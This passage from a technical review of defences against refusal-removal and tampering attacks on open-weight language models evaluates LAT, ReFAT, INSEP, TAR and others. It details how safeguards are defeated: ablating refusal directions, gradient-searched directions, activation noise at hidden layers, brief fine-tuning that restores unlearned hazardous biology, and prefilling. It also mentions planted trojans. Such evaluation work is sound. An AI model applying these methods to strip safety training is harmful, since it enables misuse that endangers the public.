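When the refusal direction was recomputed after ReFAT training and removed, the model still refused 96.2% of harmful prompts. Removing four directions lowered that to 39.2%, and removing 16 eliminated nearly all of the difference between ReFAT and the original model. Sixteen directions are less than 1% of the 2,048 dimensions in this model's residual stream, and finding them takes little compute. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal fell below 30% after the removal of four directions with ReFAT and two without it.

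Some of ReFAT's robustness in these tests also comes from over-refusal. On Llama, it refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as the original model, and on Qwen it refused 38.2%, up from 3.2%. In a smaller training run, Merchan and colleagues cut refusals of harmless prompts from 27.2% to 1.6% by penalising changes from the original model's predictions. The model still refused 77.6% of harmful prompts with one direction removed, but its MMLU score was 3.7 points below the original model's.

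### Whether ablation is the worst case

Yu and colleagues claim that ablation approximates the worst case, based on a comparison with 99 random directions rather than a gradient search. All the vectors in that comparison had length 1, but the component that ablation removes can have any length.

The printed formulas don't quite match the claim either. They add the refusal direction, although an attacker would subtract it. They also define a model's safety as

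$$z = \frac{\log p(\text{refusal})}{\log p(\text{harmful answer})}$$

which gets smaller as refusal becomes more likely. If the two logarithms are −5 and −50, $z$ is 0.1, and if an attack swaps them, it is 10. Read literally, the experiment would show that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse more than random vectors do. The code may have the signs right, but the formulas as printed don't test an attack.

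Merchan and colleagues ran the missing gradient search, optimising directions to make refusal less likely while changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts as little as possible. Removing a single optimised direction cut the ReFAT model's refusal rate from 100% to 60%. Removing a recomputed mean difference had barely changed that rate, though on a slightly different set of prompts. The mean difference is therefore far from the most damaging direction to remove from a model trained against mean differences, which agrees with the results for DeepRefusal.

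The search also sometimes missed stronger attacks. The ReFAT model refused 53.0% of harmful prompts with four optimised directions, 40.8% with eight, and 75.8% with sixteen. Extra directions shouldn't weaken the best attack, so the rise at sixteen means that the optimiser got stuck. With eight directions, the search did worse than repeated mean differences, which had already pushed refusal below 30%.

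### Hiding the direction from the attacker

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, think that defences like ReFAT have a basic weakness because they leave harmful and harmless activations far apart, so an attacker can always estimate a new direction from other prompts, another layer or another token position. Merchan and colleagues' measurements support the premise that the activations stay separated, since a linear classifier could still tell harmful from harmless prompts with 99.3% accuracy inside the ReFAT model. But a model has to keep this information in some form to refuse selectively.

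Brugere and colleagues' alternative, also called INSEP, trains the two groups of activations to overlap along the mean difference while preserving the model's answers. It had the best average score in their comparison with six other defences, including ReFAT and LAT, on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The score combines harmfulness with measures of answer quality, so a defence can't score well by producing nonsense. They also cite newer attacks that go beyond a single mean difference. One removes a set of local directions and defeats circuit breakers, a defence that had withstood the removal of one direction.

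Merchan and colleagues tried a similar idea, but the robustness it seemed to add depended on which layers the attack could use. They trained a model to shrink the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, with a penalty for changing its predictions. Their first attack followed common practice and ignored directions from the last fifth of the layers. It needed 11 directions to push refusal below 30%, compared with four for the original model. When the attack could use every layer, three directions were enough. They didn't repeat that test on ReFAT.

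## Tests that move the attack to other layers

LAT trains a model against perturbations at layers the developer chooses, but an attacker with the weights can perturb other layers. Several teams have compared training layers, but they nearly always tested the finished model with text attacks rather than attacks on its hidden layers.

### Choosing the layer to train

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with input-level adversarial training and with their random-noise controls. In their two language tasks, input-level training perturbed the token embeddings, so the comparison with LAT mainly measures the effect of moving the perturbation deeper into the network.

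In each task, eight hidden triggers (trojans) were planted in a model, which was then fine-tuned on clean data with each method. The comparison used each method's frontier, meaning the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean performance and robustness.

| Task and model | Layer perturbed in LAT | Test of robustness | LAT compared with input-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | Just after the last convolutional block | 18 kinds of image attack not used in training | 68% greater gain in the area under the frontier |
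| Detecting descriptions of injuries, DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | Adversarial texts written by people | 1.1% greater gain |
| Text generation, Llama-2-7B | 4 of 32 | Loss on undesirable text | Better on one dataset, about equal on the other |

The results for triggers were more mixed. In the image task, LAT's gain was 68% greater for triggers that were small patches, but only 1.5% greater for triggers that were natural features of the images. In the injury task it was 1.0% greater. In text generation, LAT removed the same eight triggers better than embedding-space training when the clean data came from Anthropic's collection of preferred answers, but worse when it came from BeaverTails, a collection of answers labeled for harm.

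Some of LAT's advantage may come from tuning. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one with good clean and robust performance, whereas input-level training has no layer to choose. Tuning could account for a difference of about 1%, but it would explain little of a 68% difference.

The published layer sweep for the injury classifier averages results over three training runs. Perturbing most early layers during training worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best. The sweep varied only the layer perturbed in training, and the test attacks were always text, so it doesn't show whether a model trained against perturbations at layer 3 resists them at layer 10.

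Training also made some failures worse. In the image task, most checkpoints from most runs of input-level training were less robust to the 18 new attacks than the model was before training. In text generation, fine-tuning with some settings and stopping times made Llama-2-7B more likely to produce the planted response to a trigger, even though the data contained no triggers. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, so the effect doesn't require searching for the worst perturbation. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't directly detect the increase.

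Later experiments also favour early or middle layers. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied targeted LAT to 66 short statements about personality instead of harmful requests. The perturbations pushed the model to agree with statements such as "I insult people", and training taught the model to disagree anyway. They perturbed one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time and found that perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced the success of harmful requests most. Perturbing only the embeddings or only the final layers worked much less well. Larger perturbation budgets during training always helped, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond an L2 norm of 1. They used a norm of 6.

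*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compares LAT with CAT on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. GCG changed Llama-3.1-8B's classification 2% of the time after LAT and 8% after CAT. The rates were 10% and 35% for Qwen2.5-3B, and 14% and 19% for Pythia-1.4B. The two methods differed in more than the layer, because LAT updated all the weights and CAT updated less than 1% of them.

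The paper's own method trains a small correction to the activations at one layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On Pythia-1.4B, a correction near the end of the network did much worse against GCG than one at an early or middle layer. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token position, and 26% when it covered the last 20. The paper proves that perturbations at uncorrected positions can still reach the last position through attention in the next layer. An attacker can therefore get around a defence by moving to another position as well as to another layer.

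### Four spaced layers

Sheshadri and colleagues report that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. After trying different sets, they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. They don't publish the comparison, so it isn't clear how large the benefit was or which attacks it helped against.

Perturbations at successive layers can add up, so the benefit might come from the larger combined perturbation rather than from covering more of the network. Comparing four layers at a budget of $\varepsilon$ each with one layer at up to $4\varepsilon$ would help separate these explanations.

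Merzouk and colleagues provide some support for the heuristic. They reached a given level of robustness in fewer training steps when they perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together than when they perturbed any single layer. This is evidence that training is faster, but the final model is not necessarily more robust.

Results for image classifiers are less favourable. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a classifier against attacks on its input and on one hidden layer. It classified 53.8% of attacked images correctly when they used the best single layer, and 53.5% when they picked one of four layers at random at each training step. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb all four layers at once, so the two methods aren't equivalent, but covering more layers doesn't always help.

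Sheshadri and colleagues found an exception to the heuristic in their experiments. One of their methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge scrambles the activations at a chosen layer, and with this method LAT worked best when it perturbed the activations immediately before that layer.

Other researchers have since adopted spaced layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* places its perturbations at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth and uses the same budget for three models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* combines three spaced layers with the embeddings. In a 32-layer model, any such choice leaves about 28 layers where training never adds a perturbation.

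### Noise as long as the activation

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, attacked nearly every layer of 12 open models, one layer at a time. Their activation steering attack adds random noise to that layer's activation before the model generates each token. The noise therefore affects the answer's token positions, which targeted LAT and CAT don't perturb in training.

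Before adding the noise $\delta$ to an activation $h$, they rescale it:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. The fraction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $\delta'$ has the same mean and standard deviation as $h$. The squared length of any vector with $d$ entries is $d(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, which gives

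$$\lVert\delta'\rVert^2 = d\left(\mu(h)^2 + \sigma(h)^2\right) = \lVert h\rVert^2$$

The rescaled noise $\delta'$ therefore has the same length as the activation $h$. For example, if $h = (5, 1)$, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the original noise is $(-0.4, 0.8)$, then the fraction is $(-1, 1)$ and $\delta' = (1, 5)$. Both $h$ and $\delta'$ have length $\sqrt{26}$.

Gu and colleagues' noise is as long as the activation it perturbs, although they describe their perturbations as small. CAT's smallest budget, by comparison, is 5% of the average embedding length. If the activation's mean is close to zero, the random noise is nearly perpendicular to the activation and turns it by about 45 degrees. Most of the noise presumably points in directions that have little to do with refusal, as with the random embedding noise that Dubey and colleagues tested.

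The rescaling keeps the output readable in some models. Without it, the perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers rose from about 890 to over 620,000. With it, the perplexity was about 700. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed below 8 either way. Unscaled noise in thousands of dimensions has a length of about 60 regardless of the activation, so it could be large relative to the activations at one layer and small relative to those at another.

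But the rescaling also fixes the size of the attack, so the main results can't show how the success rate changes with size. The only test over a range of sizes used 20 requests on Llama-3.2-3B, a base model without safety training, and measured the loss on the model's original answer instead of the success rate. That loss changed much more sharply along a direction found with gradients than along a random one.

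A gradient version of the attack uses that kind of direction. It computes a single gradient for a compliant opening and scales the resulting vector to the activation's length. (The printed formula would push the model away from that opening, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.) At the most vulnerable layer, this raised the success rate from 41% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 45% to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The length didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from the better direction.

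### Success at any layer and at the peak layer

Gu and colleagues report two main success rates. Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if the attack on request $i$ at layer $l$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, with $N$ requests. The any-layer rate counts a request if at least one layer works, while the peak-layer rate uses the single best layer for the whole set:

$$\text{any layer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_l A_i^{(l)}, \qquad \text{peak layer} = \max_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(l)}$$

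The any-layer rate can only rise as the attacker tries more layers. With an independent 10% chance of success at each of 28 layers, it would reach about 95% even if no layer was especially weak. Real successes overlap between layers, so the rate rises more slowly, but a deeper model still gives the attack more chances to succeed. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the any-layer rate was 89% and the peak-layer rate was 45%. Part of this difference may come from making 28 tries with random noise rather than from attacking different layers. Gu and colleagues don't report a control with 28 draws of noise at one layer, which would show how much.

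Extra attempts also add false positives, as in the inpainting tests. Gu and colleagues' judge matched human labels on only 79 of 100 answers.

The peak-layer rate avoids most of this problem, but it depends on which noise is sampled. With three random seeds, it was 42%, 56% and 65% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The any-layer rate stayed between 92% and 98%, so close to the maximum that it is hard to use for comparing models.

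### Patch training

Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which the noise turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and called the collection ASABench. They used 60% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. In layer-wise adversarial patch training, they added new random noise at the layer where the attack had succeeded in each training case, and trained the model to give its original safe answer. The training took only 20 steps.

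They then average the patched weights with the original ones to protect the model's general abilities. They set the patched weights' share, $\lambda$, to the largest value up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of the original. The table averages success over the most vulnerable layer and its nearest neighbours. All figures except the layer numbers are percentages.

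| Model | Share of patched weights | Most vulnerable layer | Success at that layer | Average success | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 20 | 17 → 16 | 33 → 20 | 32 → 18 | 39 → 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50 | 9 → 7 | 60 → 28 | 57 → 22 | 76 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 30 | 27 → 14 | 44 → 25 | 42 → 23 | 65 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50 | 14 → 19 | 36 → 13 | 29 → 9 | 91 → 87 |
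| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 20 | 23 → 15 | 40 → 20 | 40 → 19 | 41 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 17 → 14 | 35 → 30 | 35 → 28 | 82 → 79 |

The averaging step probably explains much of the difference between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept half of the patch and its average success rate fell by about 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept only a tenth and its rate fell by a fifth, or seven points. The smaller fall may be partly chance, because results on that same model varied by 23 points between random seeds.

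Gu and colleagues searched for the most vulnerable layer again after patching, which is the right way to test because an attacker would do the same. The most vulnerable layer had moved in all six models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, attacks on even the new worst layer succeeded only 28% of the time, so patching didn't simply shift the weakness elsewhere. But small moves may mean little. On the base version of the same model, the original worst layer and its neighbours had success rates between 31% and 33%, so a few requests could change which layer had the highest rate.

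These tests provide little evidence about a stronger attacker, because they used the same kind and length of noise as in training, at layers drawn from the same collection of cases. Gu and colleagues report the gradient version only for unpatched models, where it could double the success rate. Trying it on the patched models is the obvious next test.

In image experiments by Kumari and colleagues, fine-tuning with random noise at a hidden layer left accuracy under a gradient attack on the input at 47.0%, compared with 47.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Fine-tuning against perturbations found by gradient search raised it to 53.8%. If language models behave similarly, a model fine-tuned with random noise may remain vulnerable to an attacker who searches for a direction.

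Without any attack, patching cut the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AdvBench, Llama's share fell from 45.5% to 44.5%. These baselines are strange because Gu and colleagues describe the same Llama model's success rate without an attack as extremely low on the first 100 AdvBench requests, yet it was 45.5% on the other 420. A difference in set-up or judging seems more likely than such a large difference between the requests.

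### Training at some layers and attacking at others

A direct test would apply LAT at some layers of a language model and attack it at others, with perturbations of several sizes. No published study appears to have done this. Removing the refusal direction at every layer also affects untrained layers, but it tests only one direction and doesn't vary the perturbation size.

Kumari and colleagues ran the closest test, on image classifiers. They trained models against attacks on the input and then attacked the hidden layers. Accuracy under attack generally fell with depth and recovered somewhat in the last few layers, so robustness at the input hadn't carried over to the hidden layers. Adding adversarial training at a single hidden layer made most of the layers they tested more robust, including ones they hadn't attacked during training.

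That is encouraging for LAT, but Kumari and colleagues gave each layer one budget, proportional to the average change that an input attack causes there. Within that budget, the hidden-layer attacker could make changes that no allowed input could produce, so accuracy would probably fall somewhat even in a model that resists input attacks well. The hidden weaknesses also gave little help to an attacker who could change only the input. When Kumari and colleagues used them to guide input attacks, accuracy on handwritten digits was 90.8%, compared with 92.5% under the standard attack, and accuracy on two sets of photographs hardly changed.

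For a language model, it should matter whether the attack moves to an earlier or a later layer. If a developer trains against perturbations at layer 16, an attack at layer 12 changes the residual stream at layer 16, and the later layers compute everything from that changed stream. If the change at layer 16 fits within the training budget, training has already covered it, except for whatever attention has carried to the answer positions by then. An attack at layer 20 enters after the trained layer, and there may be no allowed perturbation at layer 16 that has the same effect. Layers can also enlarge or shrink perturbations, so testers should record the size of the change at the next trained layer.

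A grid like the following would fill the gap for a model with 32 layers.

| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Training | None; CAT; LAT at layer 8; LAT at layer 16; LAT at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 |
| Attacked layer | Embeddings, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 |
| Attack budget | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the training budget, and no limit |

The training budget should be the same fraction of the average activation norm at every layer, as in Casper and colleagues' sweep. Attack budgets can then be expressed as multiples of it, even at untrained layers and in the original model. For each combination of layer and budget, a judge should read the answers, and random noise of the same norm as the attack should serve as a control. These tests also need the usual checks for gradient masking and needless refusals.

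The original model's results matter because some layers are more sensitive than others even without LAT. Suppose half of the attacks on the original model succeed with a perturbation of 5% of the activation norm at layer 16 and 4% at layer 12. After LAT at layer 16, those thresholds rise to 20% and 6%. Training has made the model four times as robust at layer 16 but only 1.5 times as robust at layer 12, so an attacker would use layer 12.

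The grid has 270 cells. With 100 requests per cell and 50 search steps per request, it needs 1.35 million gradient steps, or about 2.7 million forward and backward passes. That is roughly a quarter of what R2D2 needs to train one model with the settings in its paper. A much smaller first test could use the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues have released. Attacking it at the trained layers 8, 16 and 24 and the untrained layers 12 and 20 would show whether results differ greatly between the two groups.

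## Tests that combine many kinds of tampering

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain the model instead of perturbing its activations. Testing only one attack can't show which option works best, so Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 11 attacks on the same versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

Most of these models had been through unlearning, which here meant training them to forget hazardous biology. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and added one published model, for a total of 65. One method, random misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Another combines RMU with LAT.

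They also attacked nine ready-made chat models, including the original Llama, the targeted LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, a control model with the same team's refusal training but no LAT, and a model trained to comply with everything.

Five of the attacks change only the text: GCG, PAIR, AutoPrompt, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, which searches for a string of fairly natural tokens. The embedding and latent attacks add perturbations of limited L2 norm. In the unlearning tests, the latent attack perturbs layer 5. The other four attacks change the weights. One prunes the least important 15% of them, one fine-tunes the model on unrelated harmless text, and two fine-tune it on relevant text, one by updating every weight and the other by training small added matrices (LoRA).

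Every attack had to work for all questions at once, so a correct answer has to come from the model rather than the perturbation. But Che and colleagues don't give the norm limits as multiples of the LAT training budget, so we can't tell from their results how robustness changes beyond that budget.

### What the attacks recovered

Che and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table covers five of the eight methods and gives each model's accuracy in percent and its answer quality on MT-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 1. ELM trains a model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

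| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Text attacks recovered at most 14 points of accuracy from any of the eight methods. Tampering recovered 31 to 47 points from every method except TAR, whose model could barely hold a conversation.

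Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here. The model with LAT had unlearned less to begin with, and the best tampering attack then raised its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 31 for RMU alone. Each method was trained only once, so the small differences may be due to chance, but a large benefit from LAT should have been visible.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and it needed very little training. A single update on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless papers can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. (Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The result for a single update doesn't depend on those runs.)

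The chat models did no better, as the researchers could jailbreak every safety-trained model, including the one trained with LAT. The most effective attacks were fine-tuning on at most 64 examples for at most 16 steps, and Cascade, a proprietary attack that spreads a request over several conversation turns.

### Why a weight change lies outside the budget

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem of adversarial training would say nothing about a model with other weights.

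In the earlier linear example, where the refusal score $s = w \cdot h + b$ was 0.3, an attacker had to move the activation $h$ by more than 0.15. An attacker who can edit the weights can instead lower $b$ by 0.4. The score then falls to −0.1 and the model complies. Because $h$ hasn't moved, no perturbation budget covers this attack.

Weight changes in earlier layers do move the activations. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$, the output shifts by

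$$\Delta W\,h, \qquad \lVert \Delta W\,h\rVert \le \lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$$

where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch a vector. With a training budget of 0.1 and an activation of length 10, the shift stays within the budget as long as $\lVert\Delta W\rVert$ is at most 0.01. Early in fine-tuning, the shifts may therefore resemble perturbations that LAT has trained against. But the attacker can keep training, and the shifts can build up at every layer and token position, including the positions of the answer.

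This may be why LAT sometimes slows relearning without preventing it. Sheshadri and colleagues made models forget hazardous knowledge, then trained them repeatedly on two examples. The retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. If unlearning had cut a model's accuracy from 65% to 30%, relearning would raise it to about 56% without LAT and 51% with it.

The same calculation on Che and colleagues' results gives the opposite ranking. RMU alone lowered accuracy by 44 points, and the best tampering attack restored 31 of them, or 70%. With LAT, the best attack restored 32 of 38 points, or 84%. The two papers share three authors, so a reimplementation that was unfair to LAT is an unlikely explanation. However, the attacks differed, because Che and colleagues took the best of several. LAT's advantage in a short run on two examples could disappear when the attacker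 has more data or tries more settings.

Slower relearning protects a model only if the extra time is a burden to the attacker. Che and colleagues counted between 1 and 16 forward and backward passes for a fine-tuning attack, and at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG. Even if LAT made fine-tuning 100 times slower, fine-tuning would still need fewer passes than GCG.

### Predicting one attack from another

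If different attacks succeed on the same models, a developer could estimate the results of a compute-heavy attack by running a lighter one. Across the 65 unlearned models, success rates for the different text attacks were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97). The embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and harmless fine-tuning also tended to succeed on the models where text attacks did.

Fine-tuning on relevant text predicted the success of text attacks less consistently, but it was nearly always stronger than those attacks. The better of the two fine-tuning versions did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what text attacks could achieve.

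A further test used a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models, down from 64, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still clearly predicted its success. The fine-tuning estimate is therefore usually conservative, but a text attack can exceed it.

The correlations also rest on less data than 65 models would suggest, because nearly all the models are checkpoints from eight training runs. Che and colleagues measure an attack's success by how much it raises accuracy, so the results of different attacks can rise together even if the attacks have nothing else in common. A checkpoint that has forgotten almost nothing leaves little for any attack to recover, while one near 25% accuracy leaves a lot. The researchers reduced this effect by giving more weight to checkpoints that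 had forgotten more without losing general ability.

Tampering results somewhat improved predictions of how well the worst text attack would succeed on a new kind of model. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Tampering results didn't improve predictions for the average text attack.

There is much less evidence for chat models, which matter most for LAT as a defence against jailbreaks. Che and colleagues tested only nine and found no clear relationship between the success of tampering and that of ordinary text attacks. Tampering success did correlate with Cascade's, but Cascade was generally the stronger attack. They also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 96% of the variation in attack success on these models, which is less impressive given that nine models can vary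 in at most eight independent ways.

### Later comparisons of LAT and ReFAT

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers and TAR. For each model and fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing general ability by more than 10%. They set this limit because a compliant model is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its general ability.

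StrongREJECT scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74, whatever the defence. After malicious tampering, the LAT, ReFAT and circuit-breaker models refused about 9% to 13% of the time, compared with 10% for undefended Llama. TAR refused 38% of the time but scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

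On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack did much less damage than fine-tuning. Each run of the embedding attack took seven to eight times as long as fine-tuning, so Hossain and colleagues used fixed settings instead of searching for stronger ones, which may partly explain its low scores. A developer who tested only this attack would have used more computation and badly underestimated the risk.

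A smaller experiment by the same team shows what can happen when an attack is stronger than the one a developer prepared for. Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, trains a model so that a simulated step of such fine-tuning does less damage. The researchers tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. It lowered the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model they tested this way scored at least 0.82.

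Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured models throughout 500 steps of fine-tuning on biology text instead of only at the end. At each checkpoint they multiplied safety by capability:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{accuracy on hazardous biology}) \times (\text{accuracy on general tests})$$

Over the whole run, the LAT model scored 0.321, undefended Llama-3.1-8B 0.316, circuit breakers 0.297, and TAR either 0.145 (the paper's table) or 0.161 (its text). The LAT model's 0.005 lead over the undefended baseline is consistent with LAT making no difference, although Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that LAT outperforms the baseline. Changing the batch size of the attack moved the baseline's score by 0.022, and each accuracy comes from only 100 questions per test. The baseline is also a newer version of Llama than the one the LAT model is built on.

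A model can also score well because it knows less to begin with. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, ranked first of the 11 models with a score of 0.358. The researchers suggest its carefully selected training data may explain this.

### Attacks that need no training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two kinds of attack other than fine-tuning substantially increased harmful responses. One combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal direction. The tests covered three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, two of which had safeguards built into their training. They didn't include CAT, LAT or ReFAT, so the results can't be used to rank these defences.

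Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, didn't test them either, but their results show that resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 50.4%, but removing the refusal direction still succeeded 83% of the time. Their own method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), trains against removal of the direction, as ReFAT does. It lowered that attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning at 76.8%. Combining ART with TAR brought the rates to 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning.

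To measure these removal rates, Kuo and colleagues removed the direction at each of 32 layers with three different strengths, and counted a request as broken if any of the 96 attempts worked. The extra attempts explain only part of the attack's success. Against SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, the single setting that worked best on a separate set of requests still broke 58% of one benchmark's requests, compared with 73% for all 96 attempts.

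Brugere and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training-free attacks on LAT and ReFAT. They retrained each defence on eight models and ran five attacks. Four of these edit the weights to remove refusal directions, and the fifth is prefilling. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Affine editing removes the usual mean difference but adds an offset, and Heretic automatically searches for the best layers and strengths.

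| Training | Mean difference | Affine editing | Several local directions | Heretic | Prefilling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.499 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.225 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.352 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.586 |
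| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.083 |

Affine editing and prefilling had almost no effect on models trained with LAT, but removing the plain mean difference did about as much damage as on undefended models. Testing with only one of these attacks could therefore make LAT look either very effective or barely effective.

Some of LAT's low scores also come from models that refuse too much, such as the LAT version of Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 86% of harmless requests. On Brugere and colleagues' combined score for safety and answer quality, where higher is better, LAT scored 0.517, compared with 0.469 for undefended models and 0.391 for ReFAT. LAT loses 58% of its score if the attacker picks the best of the five attacks for each model.

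ReFAT's result is the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found, which was that ReFAT resisted removal of the refusal direction far better than any other method. Brugere and colleagues trained every defence with its default settings, which may suit some of the eight models badly. When they searched for better settings, most of the defences they tried improved, by up to 0.32, but they left out LAT because of training problems. The comparison also favours INSEP, their own method, because the attacks estimate refusal directions from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training data.

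Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these differences. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness was 0.790 with LAT, 0.769 with ReFAT, 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main evaluation partly because it doesn't distinguish between defences. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has good reason to include it, because the similar scores suggest that these defences give little protection against fine-tuning.

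### Rankings and worst cases

Across the comparisons, neither LAT nor ReFAT clearly resists fine-tuning better than an undefended model. A model trained with TAR resists it better but loses much of its general ability. These findings match Che and colleagues' results.

Against other attacks, the defences have no stable ranking. LAT does worse than circuit breakers on Che and colleagues' combined measure of forgetting and usefulness (0.73 against 0.96), but better in Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, which method does better depends on whether the score includes answer quality. Rankings can also change between versions of one benchmark. An earlier abstract for *TamperBench* listed a method called Triplet as a leading defence, but in the later version Triplet mostly matches the undefended model under malicious attacks.

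A set of attacks can show relative strengths like these, but its worst result is only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that when researchers test defences against malicious fine-tuning, they mostly use fixed attacks that ignore how the defence works. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings of a standard attack, which makes the test stronger, but they didn't design the attack around the particular defence.

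None of these comparisons includes a model trained with CAT. The defended models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Che and colleagues used only versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but neither had LAT, ReFAT or any other added defence. After LoRA fine-tuning, these models had harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93, slightly higher than those of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.
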